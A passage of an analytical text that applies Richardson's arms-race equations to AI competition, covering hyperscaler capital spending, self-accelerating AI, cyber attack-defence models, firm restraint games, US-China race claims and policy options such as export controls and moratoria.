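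There are only hints about the value of k. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta will have "industry-leading levels of compute", which is a target relative to its rivals, but we can't infer from it how much more Meta would spend if a rival added another $10 billion.

### Richardson's plot for AI spending

Capital spending is the only one of these measures with enough figures to repeat Richardson's plot. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024) gives a total of $127 billion for Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2023, about the same as in 2022. The total was $212 billion in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), and $344 billion in 2025. The companies' plans for 2026 add up to about $590 billion. The last column of the table comes from the best-fitting straight line.

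| Years | Mid-year total ($ billion) | Actual or planned increase | Increase on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 127 | 0 | 28 |
| 2023–24 | 170 | 85 | 56 |
| 2024–25 | 278 | 132 | 127 |
| 2025–26 | 467 | 246 | 252 |

The slope is 0.66 per year, compared with 0.73 for Europe in 1909–13, and the line crosses the axis at about $84 billion. If the companies were alike and Richardson's theory applied, the positive slope would mean a runaway race, with the excess over $84 billion roughly doubling every year.

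The line accounts for about 95% of the variation in the increases, a weaker fit than Richardson's 99.9%. The largest miss is in 2022–23, when spending should have risen but stayed flat while Amazon was cutting back after its pandemic expansion. Adding Meta and starting in 2023 gives a slope of 0.59 and an almost perfect fit, but with only three points. A series in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* for the largest American builders runs from $159 billion in 2022 to a forecast $777 billion in 2026, with a slope of 0.77. So the slope is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on which companies are included and how accurate the 2026 forecasts are.

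Analysts expect the exponential growth to end soon. Extending the trend in Vanguard's series would give about $1.6 trillion for 2027, but the consensus forecast is $1.1 trillion, followed by $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

Like the two alliances' budgets, the companies' separate budgets fit Richardson's simplest version badly, because the gaps between them do not settle. Microsoft outspent Google by about $9 billion in 2023, $23 billion in 2024 and $26 billion in 2025. For 2026, Google plans to outspend Microsoft by about $30 billion.

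There are too few figures to make a comparable plot for the Chinese companies. Rhodium's estimates imply that their spending will increase by about 470 billion yuan in 2026, and its forecast of more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2027 implies a smaller increase of roughly 270 billion or somewhat more. Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence* predicted that Chinese cloud companies' spending would rise 65% in 2025. If the same rate applied to Rhodium's 13 companies, their spending increased by about 180 billion yuan that year. The annual increase would then grow in 2026 and shrink in 2027 while spending kept rising, so a single slope would have little meaning.

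### Shared demand, common suppliers and expected profit

The American slope does not require any company to react to another. Suppose customers' demand for AI computing, Z, grows at 0.66 per year, and each company spends a fixed amount plus a share of that demand:

x = c₁ + m₁Z

y = c₂ + m₂Z.

Since Z′ = 0.66Z, it follows that x′ = 0.66(x − c₁) and y′ = 0.66(y − c₂). The total then follows Richardson's line, as in the model without reaction for 1909–13, here with a crossing point at c₁ + c₂. If one company closed down, its own spending would end, but the others would keep spending as before.

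The builders mostly talk about demand and profit. Amazon told investors in October 2026 that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft has pointed to signed customer orders, and Alibaba expects to recover its investment in computing within three years. This is evidence for a large and growing g, but it doesn't rule out a reaction to rivals. An executive asking shareholders to accept negative cash flow has good reason to emphasise customers over fear of a competitor. Expected profit may also depend on rivals, since a company that runs short of capacity could lose customers to a rival with enough.

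Common suppliers are another explanation for why the builders' spending rises together. In its review of 2024, Platformonomics described a supply chain short of components, with electric power the scarcest resource, and identified Microsoft as Nvidia's biggest customer. If all the builders are waiting for the same chips and grid connections, they will all spend more whenever the suppliers expand. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

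Shortages can hide a reaction as well as look like one. When one company buys scarce chips, fewer are left for its rivals, so their spending may fall even if they want to respond. An analyst would then estimate too low a k, or even a negative one. The influence of shared chip shortages on US and Chinese spending may be weakening. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their planned 2027 spending from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026).

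### When AI speeds its own development

Now let x and y be the capabilities of two sides' AI systems, on some open-ended scale. A warship does not help to design the next one, but an AI system may. Suppose each unit of capability a side already has adds s units of further progress a year. The first equation becomes

x′ = ky − (a − s)x + g.

Self-acceleration therefore works like negative fatigue. If s is greater than a, the coefficient of x changes sign, and x grows exponentially at the rate s − a even with no rival (k = 0).

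A modeller testing two sides must apply both parts of the general stability test, replacing a with a − s and b with b − s. The table adds the same s to both sides of the shared example (k = 0.3, l = 0.2, a = 0.4, b = 0.5).

| s (per year) | Sum of net fatigue | Product of net fatigue, minus kl | Growth rates with reactions | Growth rates without reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.14 | −0.2 and −0.7 | −0.4 and −0.5 |
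| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.04 | 0.1 and −0.4 | −0.1 and −0.2 |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.04 | 0.4 and −0.1 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.06 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.3 |

With s = 0.3, neither side would run away alone, but their reactions to each other make the race run away. In this example, that happens once s exceeds 0.2, although neither side's net fatigue becomes negative until s exceeds 0.4. With s = 0.6, both sides run away even if they ignore each other, so an agreement that ended their mutual fear would slow the growth without stopping it. In the last row, the product condition holds but the sum is negative, so both patterns grow.

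If only one side's net fatigue is negative, that side runs away, and a rival that reacts to it is pulled along.

Even this is only exponential growth. Modelling an intelligence explosion requires a nonlinear equation in which each improvement raises the percentage growth rate. The simplest is x′ = cx². If x starts at 1 and c is 0.5 per year, x becomes infinite after two years. No real quantity can do that, so the equation must fail before then, when progress runs into a limit such as computing power or the time needed for experiments.

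Measuring s is hard because it requires knowing how much faster capability improves when better AI is available and everything else stays the same. A laboratory whose AI writes most of its code has not necessarily become much faster, because its researchers may still have to wait for computing time or check the results. Epoch AI found that capital spending by five American companies grew by 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, so faster progress over that period could come from larger computing budgets. Steady progress does not prove that s is zero, since AI assistance may be making up for research problems that are getting harder.

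Earnings from AI may create a second self-reinforcing loop if they pay for more chips. This loop cannot yet sustain itself in China, where revenue from the AI laboratories of Rhodium's 13 companies covers less than 8% of their AI spending in 2026.

### An attack-defence race with a dividing line

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, present a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks on banks and other financial institutions. It is the closest of the recent AI models to Richardson's type, because two equations describe how the sides' capabilities change and neither side calculates a best strategy. Let A be the attacker's capability and P the defender's stock of prevention, such as access rights it has removed. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with Richardson's coefficients, the equations are

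A′ = A(μe^(−θP) − δ)

P′ = π − ξA.

The attacker's capability grows at rate μ when there is no prevention, and decays at rate δ. More prevention leaves less to attack, so capability grows more slowly, and θ measures the strength of this effect. The defender adds prevention at a constant rate π (a parameter, not 3.14), and each unit of the attacker's capability opens new weaknesses at rate ξ.

Nagaraj and Lee use μ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, π = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5. The balance point is at A = 0.6 and P = 1.61, and the growth rates near it are 0.173 and −0.173, so it is a saddle with a dividing line like the one in Richardson's unstable goodwill case. Prevention accumulates and the attacker's capability shrinks toward zero on one side of the line, while on the other the attacker reduces prevention to zero and its capability then grows at 0.4 per unit of time.

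We can calculate the line exactly from the equations. To contain an attacker that starts with a capability of 0.3, the defender needs more than about 0.7 units of prevention. The defender needs 1.61 units if the attacker starts at 0.6, and about 2.8 if it starts at 1.0.

But the mechanism differs from Richardson's. The defender adds prevention at the same rate whether the attacker is weak or strong, so nobody is arming out of fear. Near the balance point, each side's strength reduces the other's growth, which corresponds to negative k and l. Their product is positive, and no fatigue offsets it at that point, so the stability test fails. The attacker's own-growth term, μe^(−θP) − δ, is also positive whenever P is below 1.61, which is the same change of sign that makes self-accelerating AI run away.

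The same chapter compares the cost of prevention with that of detecting attacks. If the attacker's capability grows at a constant rate and detection has to keep pace, the total discounted cost in the example is 0.5/(0.1 − growth rate). It is 5 with no growth and 8, the whole assumed budget, with growth of 3.75%. The cost rises to 10 with growth of 5% and becomes infinite only when growth reaches the discount rate of 10%. The formula therefore does not support Nagaraj and Lee's claim that no finite budget is enough once growth exceeds 3.75%.

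Nagaraj and Lee chose illustrative values for all the parameters rather than estimating them, and they describe calibration as the central open problem. The model therefore shows that a dividing line can exist, but not which side of it any real defender is on.

### A cyber arms race that settles

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, studies a similar contest and reaches a calmer result. An attacker and a defender choose how intensively to use AI, A and D. The chance of a successful break-in is

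q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + eDσ)]

where q₀ is the chance without AI on either side and σ measures how well the defender can use its AI. The attacker's AI has two effects. It raises the potency of attacks, h, and lowers the effectiveness of the defender's AI, e.

Bono's arms race ratio, R, is the rise in the chance of a break-in from one more unit of AI on the attacker's side, divided by the fall in that chance from one more unit on the defender's side. Before either side uses AI, R is the attacker's initial gain in potency divided by the defender's initial effectiveness.

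For example, suppose the attacker's first unit adds 0.5 to h and reduces e by 20%, and eσ is initially 1. If the attacker has no AI yet, R = 0.5 + 0.7D. The defender has the advantage at first, but loses it once D exceeds about 0.71, because an attacker gains more from undermining a large defence than a small one.

An R greater than one does not mean that the race runs away, since it compares the effects of investment and leaves out what investment costs. Each side moves towards its best response, A*(D) or D*(A):

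A′ = A*(D) − A

D′ = D*(A) − D.

This is the target form of Richardson's equation with an adjustment speed of 1. Here the targets come from each side's payoffs, so the model lies between Richardson's type and a game in which each side chooses strategically. Bono proves that if the best responses are bounded and there is only one equilibrium, the two sides reach it from any starting point, though it may be an expensive one.

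The main result concerns defenders with many systems to protect. If a warning from one system fully helps to detect attacks on the others, R does not depend on the number of systems. If warnings don't help to detect attacks on other systems and the defender has to spread its effort, protection per system falls towards zero as the number of systems grows. Bono assumes the functions and parameters rather than fitting them to data on attacks or security budgets.

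Bono's results differ from Nagaraj and Lee's largely because the two models make different assumptions. Bono's attacker pays for each unit of AI and stops when another unit isn't worth its cost. In Nagaraj and Lee's equations with the dividing line, the attacker's capability adds to its own growth, and neither side's payoff affects its behaviour.

### A simulated race between five countries

*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024) cites Richardson as an inspiration and simulates the United States, China, Germany, India and Russia month by month. Despite its title, the countries follow fixed rules instead of choosing strategies. A country's development level p changes according to

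pₜ₊₁ = (1 + 0.1M + 0.05q)pₜ

where M is its market share and q its investment. A country with less than 10% of the market raises its investment by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.3 each month, while one with more than 30% makes small random changes in either direction. Once a country's return passes 900 million, its development grows by 20% a month, or almost ninefold in a year.

The United States "dominated" in all ten simulations, China in nine, Germany in seven, and India and Russia in none. According to the preprint, these results suggest that a few countries tend to control AI and that the world of 2028 may be radically different.

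The results cannot support this. All five countries follow the same rules, so if one always wins and another never does, the difference must come almost entirely from the starting values the modeller chose. Every country with positive investment grows exponentially even without rivals, so runaway growth is an assumption of the model. The formula for returns also multiplies development by e^(1−q), so more investment immediately lowers a country's return, although the text describes the opposite effect.

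The program also reports that −16 simulations ended without a dominant country, which the preprint attributes to a small bug. The program subtracts 26 instances of domination from ten simulations. The larger problem is that three countries can "dominate" the same market at once. The coefficients are round numbers set by hand, not derived from data.

### Two firms that choose how fast to go

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable AI so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their game, each firm chooses its speed of development, between zero and one, at every moment, knowing that the other will respond. The model has no fatigue term because development costs nothing.

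A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed v, less than one. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits may happen at any time. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns e^(αA − βB), so its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

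The simplest case has a constant risk λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. Suppose both firms start exactly on it. If they slow down together to speed v, they avoid the risk but give up profit growth of (1 − v)(α − β). If one firm slows down alone while its rival keeps racing, it gives up more, (1 − v)α, because its rival does not slow down in return. These two amounts determine the outcome:

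- If λ is below (1 − v)(α − β), racing at full speed is an equilibrium, and permanent joint restraint is not.
- If λ is between the two amounts, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − v)α, restraint is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both firms would be better off slowing down together, but each would still race if it expected the other to race regardless. Faster progress in safety lowers both limits, to 0.1 and 0.2 at v = 0.9, because a firm that keeps to the safe speed then gives up little growth.

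Whether firms race also depends on where they start. If the leading firm is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period without growth, during which a disaster could still happen. Firms that would have held back at the threshold may then prefer to race.

Fudenberg and Koh's "racing" differs from Richardson's runaway race. In their model, capabilities also rise without limit under restraint, but only as fast as safety research. The danger comes from the gap between capability and safety, which Richardson's equations have no variable for. A modeller who tracked only x and y would therefore classify the safe and dangerous outcomes the same way.

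Secrecy makes restraint harder. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden, and have no effect on profits or risk, until the firm releases them after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an understanding can then build a lead before its rival notices. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of 0.9, restraint survives only if the delay is at most about 0.6 time units. At a risk of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh chose their values to illustrate the theory and did not estimate them, so these limits cannot be converted into months.

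## Checking a claim that AI rivals are in a runaway race

In June 2025 the American Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, testified that "we are in an AI arms race with China" and that a lack of energy was holding the United States back (GovCIO Media & Research, *DOI Must Modernize Energy to Win AI Race, Secretary Says*). *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in military AI, in which both countries would be safer if they showed restraint, but each speeds up for fear of the other. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that there is a race.

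These statements conflict less than they seem to. Burgum did not say whether the race would ever settle. Capri's account implies that each side reacts to the other, but two sides in a prisoner's dilemma can still settle at a stable, wasteful level of arms. Arbel and Tokson mainly object that AI has no finish line and that rivals soon copy a leader's advances, so nobody can win for long, but a runaway race in Richardson's sense has no finish line either. They also warn that talk of a race may create one through the mutual reaction Richardson described, because each country's investment looks threatening to the other and each round seems to confirm that the competition is real.

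From here on, x is the American level and y is the Chinese level, so k is the American reaction to China and l is the Chinese reaction to the United States.

### What would have happened anyway

People on both sides say they are reacting to a rival, but a government may say this to justify what it already wanted to do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), former White House official David Edelman calls the race largely an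 after-the-fact rationalisation in the United States, though he thinks it shapes Chinese policy more deeply.

It is better to look at what each side did after a sudden change in the other. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched recent American ones at reasoning. Goldstein and Salib (2025) report in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited it as a reason for tighter chip controls.

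The American reaction is much harder to find in the spending figures. By Platformonomics' count, the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google and Microsoft grew by 67% in 2024, before R1, and by 62% in 2025, so it grew no faster after R1 than before. k could still be positive, because R1 also suggested that good models might need fewer chips, which could have hidden a reaction. Amodei argued that R1 was about as good as the existing trend would predict, in which case it was not much of a shock.

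R1 may itself have been a reaction to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, released four months earlier. Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors redirected their efforts towards reasoning models because o1 had shown that the approach worked. They also cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train their own models on the answers.

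But copying is a different kind of reaction from fear. A laboratory can copy only what its rival has and it lacks, so the effect depends on the gap, x − y, and disappears when the two are level. This is the rivalry version of the equations, which always settles if both sides feel some fatigue. Fast copying therefore shows that a lead is hard to keep, and is not evidence of a runaway race. (A leader whose AI speeds up its own development could still run away.)

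American chip controls are the other obvious shock. The United States first imposed broad limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. China's main state fund for the chip industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, so it was already growing before the controls. If the third round had grown by the same 47% as the second, it would have reached 300 billion yuan. The other 44 billion may be a reaction to the controls. The real effect could be larger, since the 2019 round came a few months after American restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei and may have been partly a reaction to them.

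Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says the controls slow Chinese laboratories in the near term but encourage China to build its own chip industry. Bessent likewise reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence. Even so, China would be reacting to being cut off from chips, not to the size of America's AI effort. In the equations, that reaction belongs mostly in China's grievance, h, and is little help in estimating l.

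New American restrictions may allow a cleaner test. In November 2026 the Commerce Department acted to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. If this reduces China's computing capacity and k is positive, American companies should build more slowly than they otherwise would. If they are competing mainly with each other, their pace should not change, which would fit Chan's view that a race among American laboratories drives their huge spending on computing.

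### Reactions against brakes

Nobody has measured the defence or fatigue coefficients for AI rivals, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on them. Suppose both fatigue coefficients are 0.2 per year. Over 2025 and 2026, spending averages about $573 billion a year for the four largest American builders and $104 billion for the 13 Chinese companies that Rhodium Group follows. The Chinese companies' spending rises by $70 billion even though the fatigue term lowers it by about $21 billion, so other terms must add about $91 billion. If all of that is a reaction to American spending, the Chinese defence coefficient, l, is about 0.16 per year.

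The race then runs away if k is above 0.25. At that value, fear of China would add about $26 billion a year to American spending, which is due to rise by $314 billion in 2026. An analyst could hardly detect an effect that small in the companies' accounts. If only a quarter of the Chinese push is a reaction to the United States, k has to exceed 1.0 for the race to run away, and fear of China would have to add about $105 billion a year.

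So neither Burgum nor his critics can settle the question by pointing to total spending. Burgum's remark about energy describes something that slows the race. Edelman adds that new power plants in the United States wait a long time for a grid connection, and that companies have announced many more data centres than are nearing completion. If these shortages are part of the American fatigue coefficient, removing them makes a runaway race easier to start. Lowering a from 0.2 to 0.15 would lower the limit on k from 0.25 to 0.19.

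Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would escape such constraints. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the final bottlenecks. Their argument is plausible, but they don't measure how much AI would accelerate its own improvement.

### Growth, and whether the label fits

A race between the two countries could be unstable and still explain little of the growth in AI spending. With k at 0.5, twice the limit, the calculation above gives a growth rate of 0.08 per year. At that rate, the distance from equilibrium doubles in about eight and a half years, while the American companies' spending is on course to double in about 15 months.

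The defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that "arms race" is the wrong label, based on how fast military spending grows. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses Michael Wallace's definition, under which military spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year and in an arms race by more than 10%, sometimes by 20 to 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that American military AI research cost $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition". He also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

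Wallace's test would miss an intense contest over a small part of the budget. If AI makes up 0.7% of military spending, it would have to grow more than fifteenfold in one year to raise the total by 10%. Still, Scharre is right that a contest of this size isn't using up either country's wealth. Commercial AI spending is growing by well over 10% a year, but most of it does not buy weapons. Wallace also excluded growth with domestic causes, so his definition requires evidence that the rivals are reacting to each other, as well as rapid growth.

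Those who call the AI competition an arms race count different things. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, calls it mainly a "latent arms race", a race for resources such as chips, computing power and talent. This fits American policy, since the chip controls target these resources. The thesis links latent races most closely with war, but argues that races seen as threatening a nation's survival can encourage cooperation. It places the American-Chinese competition in both groups, so its classification does not clearly predict either outcome.

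The choice of measure can also decide the answer in advance. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which matter, that someone could pick figures to support almost any story.

### Whether AI can retaliate

In the missile-war model, arms levels affect the chance of war through the weapons that survive a first strike. AI has no obvious equivalent to these surviving weapons. A country could keep copies of its AI models in several places, but a surviving copy could threaten an attacker with unacceptable losses only if it had weapons to control or could reach the attacker's computer systems.

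For now, retaliation would still be nuclear, so the question is whether AI could help a first strike destroy more of the retaliatory force. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. AI that could find submarines or improve missile defences would be a different danger, because fewer missiles would survive or get through. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) address the wider dispute over whether human-level AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of destruction.

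Fear of future AI could also cause a war. Goldstein and Salib point out that a country might attack because it expects to be weaker later, much as the states in Fearon's model may fight to avoid a build-up. War could then come while x and y were still low, because the country would be acting on a forecast of them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence for this situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that seemed close to dominating the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project, at first covertly and then, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. This expectation would discourage it from trying to dominate them.

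Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that this would work as nuclear deterrence does. Rivals may not know how far a project has progressed or agree on what should trigger an attack, and sabotage may not delay it for long. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If its rival has an even chance of noticing in time, and sabotage then delays the leader by eight months, the expected delay is four months, so the leader can still expect to finish first.

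In the missile-war model, stronger silos make peace more secure because missiles that survive a first strike help to deter it. Stronger data centres instead weaken deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, since a side whose AI project can survive sabotage has less reason to hold back. For the threat to work, both sides would have to leave their most valuable projects exposed, and a false report of a breakthrough could then provoke an attack.

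### Faster decisions in a crisis

Many people also worry that AI will make decisions too fast. Scharre describes an "arms race in speed", in which each military automates more of its operations to keep up with the other, and humans eventually lose control of the fighting. He compares this with automated trading, which can make share prices collapse within moments. Stock exchanges have a regulator who can halt trading, but nobody has the power to halt the fighting between two countries at war.

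This is a claim about crises, and the delay results do not support a similar claim about the build-up of arms. If only news of the rival is late, the delay never makes a stable race unstable. If each side also responds late to its own arms, shorter delays are safer. Speed can do harm if it means responding more strongly to information that is as old as before. In the shared example with both terms delayed, doubling all four defence and fatigue coefficients would halve the longest safe delay, from 2.24 to 1.12 years.

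In a crisis, leaders need time to check whether an alarm is real. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that the superpowers kept proxy wars under control in the Cold War partly because they had hours to decide. They treat shorter decision times as a cause of escalation and consider the faster build-up of AI weapons separately. They judge the direction of each effect but do not estimate its size.

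According to Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Such an agreement could make a crisis safer without changing any coefficient in Richardson's equations. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

### Policies read through the coefficients

| Policy | What it changes | Effect on stability | Effect on levels |
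|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed spending limit | Puts a ceiling on x and y | None once it ends | Lower while it lasts |
| Tax that rises with spending | Raises a and b | More stable | Lower |
| Verification | Lowers k and l if uncertainty feeds fear | More stable if they fall | Lower if they fall |
| Goodwill measures | Lower g and h | None | Lower |
| Export controls | Lower l or limit y, but may raise h | More stable if l falls | Depends on h |
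| Moratorium | Holds x′ and y′ at zero | None once it ends | Constant while it lasts |

Recent diplomacy has mostly produced goodwill measures. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In the shared example, halving both grievances would halve both sides' levels, to about 23 and 14 units. If the race is unstable, reducing grievances only slows it. Actual goodwill, which makes the grievance terms negative, could reverse it, provided both sides start below the dividing line.

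*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) quotes China's ambassador, Xie Feng, calling for "guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race", which is more than a call for goodwill. A brake that grew stronger as AI advanced would raise a and b and could stabilise a runaway race. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

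Export controls may cause enough resentment to cancel or even reverse their effect. Suppose that in the shared example they reduce the second side's ability to respond, so that l falls from 0.2 to 0.15. The two sides' levels drop from 46.4 and 28.6 units to 41.9 and 22.6. If the controls also raise the second side's grievance from 5 to 7.3, both levels return to where they started. If the second side then builds its own chip industry and l recovers to 0.2 while the grievance stays at 7.3, the levels rise to about 51 and 35. This matches Chan's distinction between the near-term and later effects, although nobody has measured how much resentment the controls cause. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' concern that the latest chip curbs will strain the goodwill from the November summit.

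Verification reduces fear only if inspectors find something less alarming than the rival had imagined. Goldstein and Salib think verification could work for AI because the most powerful systems need large, conspicuous data centres. They propose a joint American-Chinese laboratory, and argue that if both countries were confident it had the best models in the world, they would need to know less about other models. But counting data centres would not reveal a better training method, and R1 showed how much that can matter.

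A moratorium stops growth only while it lasts, unless the two sides use the time to change their reactions or their brakes. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China, Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. It combined a measure that would slow both sides with one likely to increase China's grievance. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). When asked about slowing down, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

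*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when two states would pause out of self-interest. Each chooses between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, which carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would harm both. The result depends on how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain they are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

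In a simplified version with two equal states, winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone has an 85% chance of winning and a 15% chance of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. It therefore prefers a joint pause to racing alone only if C is above about 2.3. Even then, it would race if it expected its rival to race, because pausing alone would remove its chance of winning without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

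Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level, while Goldstein and Salib argue that cooperation makes most sense then. Both can be right, because two equal rivals have the most to gain from calling off the race together, but each also has the best chance of overtaking the other by breaking the agreement. A moratorium between equals therefore depends on whether each can find out in time to respond whether the other has stopped.
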